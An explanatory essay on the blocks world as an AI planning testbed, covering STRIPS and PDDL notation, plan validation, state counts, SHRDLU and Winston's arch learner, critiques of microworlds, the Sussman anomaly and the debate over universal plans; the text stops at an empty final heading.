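# The blocks world as a testbed for claims about agents, and what toy environments can show

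## What is the blocks world?

The blocks world is a planning domain in artificial intelligence. It consists of a table, some labelled blocks and a hand that moves one block at a time, and the task is to turn one arrangement of the blocks into another. Planning means working out, before anything moves, a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal. On their research web page, *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux acknowledge that the domain has little direct practical significance. They say it has still been by far the most common example in writing on AI planning since the 1960s because it is clear and simple.

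The best-known version is what Gupta and Nau (1992) call the elementary blocks world in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. All the blocks are cubes, and the table has room for every one of them. Each block sits either on the table or on exactly one other block, and carries at most one block. Only a block with nothing on top of it can be moved. Gupta and Nau count each transfer of a block as a single move. In another common version, a hand that can hold only one block takes the block and then releases it, so the same transfer counts as two actions. The examples below use the version with the hand.

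The blocks world leaves out almost everything else about real blocks. Its blocks have no weight, the hand never slips, nobody else touches the table, and the left-to-right order of the stacks doesn't matter. The planner also starts with a complete description of the initial arrangement.

### States and actions

A program needs the arrangement in a form it can compute with, and the usual form is a set of facts. Take three blocks, with A on B, and with B and C on the table. The state is:

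on(A,B), on-table(B), on-table(C), clear(A), clear(C), hand-empty

The fact clear(A) means that A has nothing on top of it and can be picked up. Any fact absent from the set counts as false, so there is no need to list that C is not on B. The "clear" facts are redundant, since they follow from the "on" facts. Asai (2018) points out in *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* that one could instead write a logical formula stating that no block is on A. The separate fact is the usual choice, and it keeps the conditions on each action to a simple list.

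Actions have a format of their own. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed it in 1971 for a planner named STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, and the name later passed from the program to the notation. A STRIPS action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it removes from the state and the facts it adds. The blocks world with a hand needs four such actions:

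| Action | Preconditions | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x), from the table | clear(x), on-table(x), hand-empty | clear(x), on-table(x), hand-empty | holding(x) |
| put-down(x), on the table | holding(x) | holding(x) | on-table(x), clear(x), hand-empty |
| stack(x,y), x onto y | holding(x), clear(y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x,y), clear(x), hand-empty |
| unstack(x,y), x off y | on(x,y), clear(x), hand-empty | on(x,y), clear(x), hand-empty | holding(x), clear(y) |

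If s is the current state, the next state is s minus the removed facts, plus the added ones. Facts that the action does not mention stay as they were. In the state above, unstack(A,B) is allowed, because on(A,B), clear(A) and hand-empty are all in the set. Taking those three out and putting in holding(A) and clear(B) gives:

on-table(B), on-table(C), clear(B), clear(C), holding(A)

There are two actions for lifting a block and two for letting it go. Asai attributes this to the STRIPS notation, which does not allow an "or" in a precondition, so a single lifting action could not require the block to be either on the table or on another block.

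The four actions form two pairs, and each action in a pair undoes the other. For example, after unstacking A from B, the hand can stack A back on B. A legal but foolish action in the elementary blocks world can therefore do no worse than waste time. The lecture slides *The State Space and Forward-Chaining State Space Search* (Kvarnström, 2018) contrast this reversibility with a domain in which one of the actions is cracking an egg, which no later action can undo.

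PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, came later. Drew McDermott and his colleagues developed it in 1998, mainly so that the programs entered in the first International Planning Competition could all read the same input. It keeps the STRIPS idea of an action and adds a standard syntax, together with a division of every task into two parts. The domain description lists the kinds of fact and the actions, and it is the same for every blocks-world task. The problem description lists the objects, the initial state and the goal of one particular task. For the three blocks above, with the goal of getting B onto C, the problem description could look like this:

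```
(define (problem put-b-on-c)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects A B C)
  (:init (on A B) (ontable B) (ontable C)
         (clear A) (clear C) (handempty))
  (:goal (on B C)))
```

Later versions of PDDL can also express quantities, actions that take time, and preferences among plans, none of which the ordinary blocks world needs. A classical planner is a program that takes any task written in such a language and searches for a plan. It has no built-in knowledge of blocks, and it treats the word "on" only as a label. Given a different domain description, it will plan deliveries instead.

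### Plans, and how a program checks them

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid for a task if each action is allowed at the moment when its turn comes and the last state meets the goal. For the task of getting B onto C, this plan is valid:

1. unstack(A,B)
2. put-down(A)
3. pick-up(B)
4. stack(B,C)

The goal mentions only one fact, on(B,C), so it does not matter that A ends up on the table by itself.

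A plan is optimal if no valid plan is shorter. The four-step plan is optimal because moving B from the table onto C takes two actions, and the hand can't pick up B until it has taken A off B and put A down, which takes two more. A planner could also put A on C, take it off again, put it on the table and then move B. That plan is valid but takes six actions. Finding some valid plan is easy in the elementary blocks world, but finding a shortest one can be very hard when there are many blocks.

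A task is unsolvable if it has no valid plan. According to Gupta and Nau, a task in the elementary version is unsolvable only if its goal contradicts itself, for instance by requiring both A on B and B on A, or mentions a block that is not there. Every other task can be solved by moving all the blocks to the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which moves no block more than twice.

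Extra rules make more tasks unsolvable. Suppose the table has places for only two stacks, and A is on B, B is on C, and the second place is empty. The hand can move the blocks across one at a time, which reverses their order, and it can move them back. It can never build a tower with A on C and C on B, because there is no third place to put A while B and C swap.

Checking a plan is a far simpler job than finding one. The checking program starts from the initial set of facts and takes the actions in order. It compares the preconditions of each action with the current set. If one is missing, it stops and reports the action; if all are there, it updates the set and goes on. After the last action it looks for the goal facts. Here is what happens with a three-step plan that reads quite sensibly in English (take A off B, pick up B, put B on C):

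| Step | Action | Check against the current facts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack(A,B) | on(A,B), clear(A) and hand-empty all hold | allowed; the hand now holds A, and B is clear |
| 2 | pick-up(B) | clear(B) and on-table(B) hold; hand-empty does not | illegal; the checker stops |
| 3 | stack(B,C) | none | never reached |

The hand still has A in it. Inserting put-down(A) after the first step repairs the plan.

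*Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) adds a checker of this sort to a simulated blocks world for testing language models, which are programs that generate text. A model submits a whole sequence of actions, and the checker either confirms that the sequence can run or identifies the first illegal action and explains in ordinary English which rule it breaks, so that the model can try again. A valid plan must also reach the goal, which a legal sequence may fail to do, so the instructions that Jobs and colleagues gave to their own test system list confirming the goal as a separate step.

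Checking a plan requires no human judgement, so two people who disagree about whether it works can settle the question by running the checker. Few tasks outside such small formal worlds have an answer key that is complete and free of opinion.

### How many states there are

With three blocks and an empty hand there are 13 possible arrangements. For n labelled blocks the number is

C(n−1, 0)·n!/1! + C(n−1, 1)·n!/2! + … + C(n−1, n−1)·n!/n!

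or, more compactly, the sum over k from 1 to n of C(n−1, k−1)·n!/k!. Here k is the number of stacks, n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

The formula is easier to remember with its reasoning. Lay all n blocks in a row, which can be done in n! ways. Cut the row into k pieces by choosing k−1 of the n−1 gaps between neighbouring blocks, and let each piece be a stack. Since the position of a stack on the table does not matter, the same arrangement has now turned up k! times, once for every order of the stacks, and dividing by k! corrects for this. For three blocks:

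- one stack: C(2,0) · 6/1 = 6
- two stacks: C(2,1) · 6/2 = 6
- three stacks: C(2,2) · 6/6 = 1

Helmert's *State-Space Search* (2026), a lecture for students at the University of Basel, lists all 13 arrangements of three blocks. Under the same rules, five blocks have 501 arrangements, ten have 58,941,091, and eighteen, the most in Helmert's table, have about 590 million billion. Mathematicians meet the same numbers in other settings, and the entry *Number of "sets of lists"* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the formula in a slightly different form.

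These figures assume an empty hand. Kvarnström also counts the states in which the hand holds a block, and gets 22 for three blocks and 866 for five. With three blocks, the hand may hold any one of them while the other two lie in any of their 3 arrangements, which adds 9 states.

The notation allows far more states than are physically possible. With three blocks, it can express 19 facts, including absurd ones such as on(A,A). Each can be true or false, which gives 2^19, or 524,288, combinations, but only 22 of them are sensible. From a start with all three blocks on the table, the four actions lead to those 22 states and no others, so a planner that begins in a sensible state never has to deal with the rest.

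### Variants

The blocks world also has more complex versions. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's language-understanding program of the early 1970s, worked with coloured blocks of several sizes and with pyramids, on which nothing can stand. Gupta and Nau study a version in which no object may rest on one whose top is too small for it, another in which only a limited number of blocks may touch the table, and a third with both restrictions. The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs of different sizes move among three pegs, is a special case of the third version. A blocks world can also have several hands. Asai notes that this needs only a small change to the notation, so that facts such as hand-empty include the hand they refer to.

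Jobs and colleagues include a variant that shows only the top two blocks of each stack. The planner may then be unable to work out a complete plan in advance, because the blocks underneath are hidden. This makes it useful to speak of an agent, a system that chooses each action from the history of what it has observed and done. With hidden blocks, an agent has to observe as it acts, whereas in the elementary blocks world it could carry out a valid plan without observing anything.

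### Toy environments, testbeds and benchmarks

The blocks world is a toy environment, one made small so that researchers can state a claim exactly and check it. Kvarnström tells students that such examples teach the principles without the clutter of domain details, and warns that real problems are larger and more complex.

A testbed is an environment with adjustable parameters for running experiments on agents. In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) describe one in which a simulated robot works in surroundings that change unpredictably. The experimenter can adjust both the robot and the surroundings to see which strategies do well under which conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Jobs and colleagues supply 50 blocks-world tasks in five categories, one of which consists entirely of unsolvable tasks, where the right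 response is to recognise that no plan exists. An experimenter can use the same toy world as a testbed by varying the conditions, or as a benchmark by keeping the tasks fixed.

An experimenter can also choose whether to use a run as an illustrative demonstration or to measure capability. An illustrative demonstration shows that something can happen or what a definition means, and one well-chosen case is enough. For example, the plan with the illegal second step shows what "valid" means, but not how often any planner makes that mistake. Capability is what a system can do across a stated range of tasks when given a fair chance, so measuring it requires a sample from that range. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a program to draw such samples by generating random blocks-world states, with every arrangement equally likely. This keeps an experimenter from unintentionally testing only easy cases.

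Asai tested Latplan, a planner that learns its own description of the states from pictures, on 30 blocks-world tasks with four blocks. Latplan returned a plan every time, but only 14 of the plans were correct. It solved 7 of 10 tasks when the goal was a random walk of 3 steps from the start, 5 of 10 at 7 steps, and 2 of 10 at 14 steps. Ten tasks at each distance give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A single successful run would have shown that Latplan can solve a blocks-world task from pictures, but not that it failed on most of the longer ones.

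## Why did AI researchers build microworlds?

In the 1970s AI researchers called a domain like the blocks world a microworld, meaning a deliberately simplified domain that a programmer can describe to a program in full. The word and the main argument for microworlds came from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Minsky and Papert (1970) described the field's uneven record to the US Defense Department's research agency in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*. They wrote that programs did well by human standards on puzzles and games, which have little connection to the rest of reality, but could not match a small child on tasks that required some understanding of space, time, economics or what people want.

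One of Minsky and Papert's examples is a children's story in which Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. Nothing is wrong with the ball, and Janet is only bargaining. A program that treats her remark as true, or merely as her sincere opinion, misinterprets the story. To follow it, a program needs a model of bargaining and must attribute a simpler version of that model to Bill, who may or may not see through the ploy. Minsky and Papert argued that no set of very general principles would supply this specific knowledge. Somebody had to work it out, and they proposed to do so one small domain at a time.

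### False models that are still useful

A microworld leaves out nearly everything, so most of what it contains is untrue of real objects. Minsky and Papert answered this worry with a story about a physicist analysing a mechanical system. The physicist first pretends the parts are perfectly rigid, there is no friction, and every force obeys Hooke's law, under which the force in a spring is proportional to its stretch. The equations then absurdly imply that the system offers infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency.

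The physicist keeps the model, because experience suggests that the real system has an interesting resonance near that frequency. The next step is to build a second model that includes damping and the coupling between parts, and to study it only in that region. This model has two finite resonances close together in place of the infinity. A third model might add nonlinear effects to get the fine details right.

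Minsky and Papert called each of these models a microworld, a fairyland about which "almost every statement" would be false if made about the real world. They thought it mattered more whether such a model was fruitful than whether it was true. The rigid, frictionless system, for example, was fruitful because physicists could use it to work out where to look. Philosophers writing on toy models have also pursued this idea.

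In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) also argued that a young science does best by understanding a few particular problems very thoroughly, because general speculation before then is usually unproductive. They preferred blocks and children's stories to the puzzles, games and theorem-proving of earlier AI. Their laboratory's projects on vision, language and common-sense reasoning depended on one another, and a table of blocks gave all of them the same objects to work on. The long-term plan was to build several microworlds and "knit them together".

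The physicist in the story knows that the second model is probably bad at frequencies far from the resonance, and has reason to think that this does no harm near it. In 1970 nobody in AI could say with the same confidence which omissions from the blocks world were harmless for a theory of ordinary conversation. Minsky and Papert acknowledged this, and described how to use simplified models without being misled by them as a central unsolved problem of the field.

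### Winston's arch

Patrick Winston's program, which he described in his MIT thesis of 1970, learned what an arch is from examples built out of toy blocks. It turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches". A teacher told the program whether the scene was an arch, and the program compared the new network with the one it had stored. According to Minsky and Papert's 1971 account, four scenes were enough:

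| Scene | Teacher's label | Main difference from the stored description | What the program changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two upright bricks with a third across the top | arch | nothing stored yet | stored the whole network |
| The same, but the two uprights touch | not an arch | contact between the uprights | the uprights must not touch |
| The uprights do not support the top block | not an arch | no support relations | the uprights must support the top |
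| A wedge on top instead of a brick | arch | shape of the top block | the top may be any prism |

The last step involves a guess. Winston had the program look for the smallest class already in its memory that contained both bricks and wedges, and that class was "prism". The most cautious conclusion would have been that the top must be "a brick or a wedge". If the teacher had shown the program an arch with a pyramid on top, it would have had to use the class "object", which covers everything.

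The scene with the touching uprights is what Winston called a near miss, an example that fails for one clear reason. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, a recording of a class on this method, the lecturer stresses that the student learns something definite from a single example, without needing 10,000 trials. The small world makes this possible because two scenes can differ in only one important respect, which leaves little doubt about what the teacher means.

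The program's success also depended on what Winston had put into it. It could recognise contact and support from the start, and it prioritised them over colour and most other features. In another experiment, it learned the concept of a column from stacks of three blocks and was then shown a stack of four. The smallest class it had that contained both three and four was "integer", so it generalised to columns of any number of blocks. It would have generalised differently if it had also had a class of small integers in memory. Minsky and Papert warn that examples in the wrong order could send the program irreparably off track. They also note that its description of an arch didn't explicitly represent the passage underneath. The blocks made these useful facts about learning easy to see, but they didn't show how well the method would work on photographs of buildings.

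### One command through SHRDLU

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed English sentences on a teletype, and the program replied in English and moved simulated blocks on a screen. Winograd later said SHRDLU's toy blocks were like those already used in robot projects at MIT and Stanford, though Asai credits SHRDLU with introducing the blocks world.

Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, explains why he wanted such a small subject. He thought earlier attempts at machine translation had failed because the computer lacked knowledge of the subject matter. In one of his examples, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. If the ending is changed to "because they advocated revolution", "they" refers to the women instead of the councilmen. Grammar allows either reading,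 so a reader has to choose using knowledge about councilmen and revolutions. Nobody could write down all such knowledge about the world, but somebody could do so for a table of blocks.

Suppose the user types "Pick up a big red block" when a green block is on top of the red one. We can divide SHRDLU's processing of the command into four stages, although Winograd designed the program's parts to interact throughout.

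1. **Parsing.** The program identifies the sentence as a command, takes "pick" and "up" together as the verb, and marks "a big red block" as a singular, indefinite noun phrase and the object of the verb.
2. **Meaning.** It turns the noun phrase into a search for something that is a block, is red and is big. Because the user wrote "a" and not "the", any match will do. If the user had asked for "the pyramid" with several pyramids on the table, the program would have asked which one.
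3. **Planning.** The program now has a goal, to be holding the red block. The green block is in the way, so the program sets itself the subgoal of clearing the red block. For that it needs a free space for the green one. It finds a space, moves the green block there and picks up the red block. *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a set of notes from Cardiff University, goes through the same example.
4. **Reply.** The program prints "OK" and keeps a record of what it did.

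The planning stage used a simplified version of PLANNER, a programming language designed by Winograd's MIT colleague Carl Hewitt. In PLANNER, a programmer could write a rule of the form "to achieve B, first try to achieve A". The system then found the relevant rules by itself and backed up to try another when one failed. Winograd's program could also use the record of its actions to answer questions such as whether it had touched any pyramid before it put the green one on the little cube, or when and why it had picked something up.

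Much of SHRDLU's success depended on its closed world. The program had a correct description of every object on the table because the table existed only inside the computer. The laboratory's real vision programs, by contrast, worked well only in very clean scenes with few shadows or reflections. As usual in the blocks world, no accident could upset a plan. "Block" always meant a toy, never a street or an obstruction. Above all, SHRDLU never had to work out which part of human knowledge it needed to understand a sentence, because Winograd had limited the relevant knowledge to the blocks, the table and the program's own actions.

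### Would the method grow?

In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), James Lighthill, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, gave Britain's Science Research Council a discouraging survey of the whole field. He wrote that one general cause of the disappointments was that researchers had failed to recognise the "combinatorial explosion". As a body of knowledge grows, the number of ways to group its elements grows explosively, and a program that has to search through the groupings soon runs out of time. Twenty facts have about a million possible subsets, and forty have about a trillion. The number of possible blocks-world arrangements grows in the same way as blocks are added.

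Minsky and Papert had already made a similar complaint about theorem-proving programs, which worked fairly well on small bodies of knowledge but stalled on larger ones. They proposed using specific knowledge to direct the search. In SHRDLU, for example, a rule for clearing a block means the program doesn't have to search most of the possible arrangements of the table. This is a fair but partial reply to Lighthill, because a program for everyday life would need a vast number of such rules and would then have to search among them. A few toy blocks can't show whether the rules would still guide the search well enough as it grew. In the 1990s, researchers debating simulated testbeds again raised a similar doubt about how far results from small worlds carry over.

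In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, argue that enlarging or combining microworlds could not produce the everyday world. They agree that physicists often start with a simple, isolated system and then add complications or join it to models of other systems. This works, they argue, because physical phenomena presumably all follow from lawlike relations among basic elements. Everyday life is different because areas of it such as business and the theatre make sense only to people who already share a background of human concerns, purposes and skills. These areas are local elaborations of that common world, and nobody could build the common world by adding them together. On this view, a microworld is an isolated set of facts with no human meaning rather than a small piece of the common world, and joining it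 to other such sets only produces a larger one.

One of Winograd's own examples illustrates their point. A user could tell SHRDLU that he liked blocks that were not red but did not like anything that supported a pyramid, and the program could then use this in its reasoning. But it had no account of why people like things, or of how liking leads them to ask, trade, envy or pretend. Such a program could not understand Janet's interest in Bill's ball. It could use "like" only as a label for sorting blocks, and more rules about blocks would not have changed that.

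The disagreement is over whether common-sense knowledge is large but finite, or endless. Minsky and Papert admitted that the list of concepts for Janet's story, which includes time, ownership, persuasion, food and moods, "seems at first to be endless". They expected it to level off as each new concept became harder to find, and guessed that fewer than a million statements would orient a powerful intelligence in the real world. Dreyfus and Dreyfus compare them with Edmund Husserl, a German philosopher who tried for twenty-five years to spell out the background of ordinary experience and ended by calling the work an "infinite task". They suspect that much of common sense is a skill, like a child's feel for how liquids behave, rather than a stock of facts, in which case there might be no list to complete.

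Neither side could prove its case. Minsky and Papert had no working system made of joined microworlds. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had a philosophical argument and, by the time they wrote, could point to more than a decade of failed attempts to get from microworlds to common sense. Those failures are good evidence against the methods researchers tried, but weaker evidence that no list of facts and rules could ever produce common sense.

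AI researchers mostly did not answer this argument. Papert had earlier attacked Hubert Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, complaining that people praised Dreyfus's papers for their conclusions without caring about the quality of the arguments, but he was responding to Dreyfus's earlier writing, not to the case against microworlds. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, conceded in a history of the field that the published responses to Dreyfus had not engaged with his central objection. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report one reply, that the problem must have a solution because human beings have solved it. They answer that people may get by on know-how, without the facts and rules programmers were looking for.

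### What SHRDLU was evidence of

Winograd (1974) acknowledged early on, in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, that SHRDLU and other language programs of its generation had tackled many more of the problems of language by being restricted to a very narrow domain. SHRDLU dealt with blocks, and LUNAR answered geologists' questions about rock samples from the moon.

In the same lecture he warned against judging any language program by how good its replies look. His example was Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "I am very lonely", ELIZA asked how long the user had been very lonely. It searched only for the words "I am" and copied whatever came next, so "I am therefore I think" got the reply "How long have you been therefore you think". When the replies were sensible, people took them as a sign that the program understood.

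SHRDLU did far more than this. It showed that syntax, meaning and planning can work together in a single system, and one working program is enough to establish a claim of that kind. The red-block command would have failed if the parser had found the wrong object, the search had picked the wrong block, or the planner had ignored the green one. Winograd also reported that the language programs did not depend on any special subject matter and that people had already adapted them to other uses.

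SHRDLU did not show that computers were beginning to understand language in general, as some more ambitious readers concluded. Winograd chose the sample conversation himself, so it can't show how often the program succeeded even in the blocks world, let alone in English generally. Limiting SHRDLU to the closed world of the table had also removed the difficulty he began with, since nothing it could say about pyramids would help it with the sentence about the councilmen and their permit. Minsky and Papert acknowledged in 1971 that even a young child is vastly more versatile than their "toy" programs, each of which could do only one kind of thing and usually needed major redesign to do another.

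Later attempts to extend the approach went badly. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that Winograd "lost faith" in AI and began to teach Heidegger, a philosopher central to their own argument, in his computer science course at Stanford. They were not neutral, but they also quote Winograd himself on "the difficulty of formalizing the commonsense background" that determines what is relevant in a situation. The language models that can now converse about almost any subject were built by training on enormous quantities of text, not by combining microworlds.

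Researchers still tested later programs on scenes like SHRDLU's table of simple shapes. Asai names the table as a strong influence on CLEVR, a 2017 benchmark that tests whether programs can answer questions about pictures.

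## What can a toy example prove?

Whether a single example can settle a claim depends more on the form of the claim than on how realistic the example is. SHRDLU showed that one program could combine syntax, meaning and planning, but it did not show whether the program could handle newspaper text. Researchers use toy examples to refute general claims, prove that something is possible, show what a definition means and isolate a mechanism.

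### Four uses

A general claim applies to every case of a certain kind, so a single counterexample makes it false. The counterexample can be artificial, as long as the claim covers it. If somebody claims that a planning method works in every domain STRIPS can describe, a problem with three blocks is a fair test, even if real robots never meet it. The Yale shooting problem, a short story about a gun, refuted a general claim about logics of change in the same way. But a counterexample does not show how often a method fails. A defender can retreat to a narrower claim, such as that the method works on most warehouse tasks, and the three-block problem is then hardly evidence against it.

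One case in a toy world is enough to show that something is possible there, and it refutes any claim of impossibility broad enough to include that world. It doesn't show that the same thing is possible elsewhere, because the program may depend on some convenience of the toy world. SHRDLU, for example, depended on having a complete and correct description of its table.

An example that illustrates a definition shows which cases the definition includes, as the plan with the illegal second step did for "valid". This holds wherever people use the same definition. But the example does not show that the definition captures what they care about. For instance, a valid plan can still fail on a real table if the hand slips.

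To isolate a mechanism, an experimenter changes one thing and keeps everything else fixed. Winston did this for his learning program by using near misses. In a toy environment the experimenter can know that nothing else has changed, which is seldom possible with people or large software systems. The result shows what makes the difference in that environment. In another environment the same factor may be absent or have less effect than stronger causes, so applying the result there requires separate evidence.

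### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known toy counterexample in planning begins with block C on block A, and blocks A and B on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Gupta and Nau credit Allen Brown with proposing the problem and Gerald Sussman, an MIT researcher of the early 1970s, with popularizing it.

The goal has two parts, or subgoals, and an obvious approach is to finish one before starting the other. The table below shows the moves a planner makes when it does this in each order. To keep the table short, each transfer of a block counts as one move.

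| Move | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table, to free A | B onto C; "B on C" now holds |
| 2 | A onto B; "A on B" now holds | B to the table; "B on C" no longer holds |
| 3 | A to the table; "A on B" no longer holds | C to the table, to free A |
| 4 | B onto C; "B on C" now holds | A onto B; "A on B" now holds |
| 5 | A onto B; both hold | A to the table; "A on B" no longer holds |
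| 6 | | B onto C; "B on C" now holds |
| 7 | | A onto B; both hold |

In the left-hand column, the planner has put A on B and now needs to move B, which it can't do with A on top. In the right-hand column, it has put B on C, which is on A, and now needs to move A from the bottom. It has to take B off C, which restores the starting arrangement after two wasted moves.

The shortest solution takes three moves:

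1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

Any plan needs at least three moves, because A and B are not in their goal positions and C is in A's way. The order is also fixed, because C has to move before B is placed on it, and B has to move before A is placed on it. In the version with a hand, the plan takes six actions.

The first move in this plan frees A, as a step toward the subgoal "A on B". The planner then puts B on C before completing that subgoal. A planner that must finish one subgoal before starting another cannot produce this sequence.

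### Which planners the anomaly refutes

A planner cannot solve this problem, whichever subgoal it chooses first, if it works on one subgoal at a time, makes only the moves that the current subgoal needs, and never undoes a subgoal it has achieved. If the planner can undo achieved subgoals, it can solve the problem in five or seven moves, and the example shows only that it doesn't always find a shortest plan.

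The condition about unnecessary moves is easy to overlook, but without it a planner can finish in three moves by luck. A planner that starts with "B on C" might first move C to the table, which that subgoal does not require, and then put B on C and A on B. A planner that starts with "A on B" might move C to the table to free A, then put B on C, which that subgoal does not require, before putting A on B.

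None of this refutes the practice of dividing a goal into subgoals. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, describes a remedy that he credits to Earl Sacerdoti, whose planner was called NOAH. While a plan is under construction, the planner does not have to decide the order of all its steps. Planning researchers call such a plan nonlinear. For the anomaly, a nonlinear planner can start from an unordered set of moves: C to the table, A onto B, and B onto C. They could come in six orders. The planner then adds an ordering rule wherever one move would otherwise spoil another:

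- C must go to the table before A moves, because C is on A.
- B must go onto C before A goes onto B, because A would hold B down.
- C must go to the table before B goes onto C, because B would hold C down.

Only the three-move solution satisfies all of these rules. The planner still began with separate subgoals, but it didn't choose an order until there was a reason to.

The anomaly, with only three blocks, was enough to refute the older method, but solving it does not show that a nonlinear planner will solve every other problem. Showing that required a mathematical proof, so Chapman wrote a simplified nonlinear planner named TWEAK and proved that it finds a solution whenever one exists. The theorem covers only problems that TWEAK's notation can express, and he admits that the notation is too restrictive to represent most domains.

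The anomaly also isolates a mechanism. If only C's position changes, so that it starts on the table instead of on A, a planner that begins with "B on C" succeeds in two moves without undoing anything. The trouble comes from what Gupta and Nau call a deleted-condition interaction, in which achieving one subgoal destroys another as a side effect. This does not depend on anything peculiar to blocks. A builder who plasters a wall before the electrician has run the cables has the same problem. But the comparison does not show how common such interactions are or how much extra work they cause, and Gupta and Nau found that even in the blocks world they are not what makes shortest plans hard to find.

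### Universal plans and the argument from size

A planner that solves the anomaly still assumes that nobody else touches the blocks. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, wanted robots to cope when that assumption fails. He specified a goal but no starting state, and a program computed in advance how the robot should react in each anticipated situation. He called the result a universal plan.

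The simplest way to picture a universal plan is as a table with an action for every state. For three blocks and a hand, the table would need 22 rows. If the goal is the tower in Sussman's anomaly, the action in the row for the starting state is to unstack C from A. The agent looks at the world, finds the matching row, acts and looks again. One of Schoppers's illustrations was a blocks world in which a baby wanders about and knocks things over. After each accident, the agent uses the row for the new state.

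The proposal led to an exchange of four articles in *AI Magazine* 10(4). In the first, *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) argued that the table would have to be impossibly large. He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to primitive actions, which are actions the agent can carry out immediately, so "stop and make a plan" does not count.

Ginsberg did not assume that the agent would store a literal table. He supposed that it would use a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs, which is a more general and often more compact way of storing the same function. He then counted. Suppose the agent has n sensors that each give a yes or a no, and a possible actions that the circuit can switch on or off. He assumed that every combination of sensor readings can occur, and that the readings always contain enough information to choose the right action. There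 are then 2^n situations, and the number of different universal plans is

(2^a)^(2^n)

For a circuit with g gates, a designer has to choose one of 16 types for each gate. The designer also has to connect each of the 2g + a inputs to one of g + n signals, which come from the gates and the sensors. This gives at most

16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits. A circuit describes no more than one universal plan, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans to describe. The number of plans grows so fast with n that g has to grow roughly as 2^n. Even for a single yes-or-no decision, Ginsberg's formulas imply that a typical universal plan needs about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 20 million for 30 sensors and 15 billion for 40. Settling for approximate actions doesn't help much, because the circuit needs about as many gates merely to decide whether to act at all.

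Ginsberg's blocks-world example was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be in more than 9! (362,880) situations, and the formula for arrangements with an empty hand gives 4,596,553. Nils Nilsson, the co-inventor of STRIPS, had written a universal plan for this task. Ginsberg was unimpressed because Nilsson had given his agent special sensors for how much of the word was finished and which block to move next to free another. Such sensors solve most of the problem before the universal plan begins.

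Ginsberg also used Schoppers's example of the baby to argue against him. A person who has put the same block back twice does not keep repeating the action listed in one row of a table. They might carry both blocks to the target together or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice may depend on whose baby it is. In chess, too, moving one piece by one square can change the best move. Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a compact universal plan for decisions this sensitive to detail.

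His conclusion was narrower than his title, which calls universal planning an almost universally bad idea. He denied that an agent could have a response ready for everything and so never need to think. He didn't object to preparing for every reasonably likely accident, or even for the vaguely likely ones, and he thought an approximate universal plan might be suitable for walking or playing a video game.

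### Blockhead

Ginsberg's examples of approximate universal plans included Pengi, a program that David Chapman and Philip Agre wrote to play a video game involving a penguin. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman replied that Pengi used no plans of any kind and that the counting argument did not apply to it.

Chapman first objected that Ginsberg's argument proves too much. It gives the size of a circuit for an arbitrary function, and most functions have no pattern that a circuit could exploit. The same reasoning applied to the pixels of an image would show that vision is impossible. Vision is possible because images have a lot of structure, and Chapman expected the same of everyday activity. Ginsberg had noticed a version of this problem himself. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so the argument would apply to it too. He answered that people solve planning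 problems by working out what to do, so machines presumably could as well, as long as the world is fairly predictable. Chapman pointed out that a program without a planner could exploit the same predictability.

He then described Blockhead, a program for a more general form of the fruitcake problem. Given a stack of lettered blocks as a model, it builds a copy from other blocks. It consists of a central circuit of only 152 gates and a simulated visual system. The visual system has a few markers, which work rather like fingers resting on points in a picture. The circuit can tell the visual system to move a marker, or to place one on a block with a given letter, and it learns only what is under the markers. The program works as follows:

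1. Put a marker on any block. Move it down to the table and then to the right until there are no more stacks. It is now at the bottom of the rightmost stack, which is the model.
2. Put another marker on a block with the same letter, to use in the copy.
3. Run a third marker up from that block to the top of its stack. If there is anything on the block, move the top one to the table and repeat this step.
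4. Put the block on the table if it is the first, or on top of the copy if it is not.
5. Move the marker on the model up by one block. If it is now over empty space, the copy is finished. If not, go back to step 2.

Chapman showed Blockhead solving a problem with 45 blocks. He put the number of configurations at 45!, or about 10^56, and said that the program acts correctly in all of them.

Blockhead can be so small because nearly all the differences among those configurations are irrelevant to its next action. When it digs out a block, the identity of the blocks on top does not matter, since they all go to the table. Chapman thought the problem looked hard because the world was represented as a database of facts such as on(A,B), which distinguishes every arrangement. He thought this representation harmed classical planners as much as universal plans.

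### What Ginsberg could still maintain

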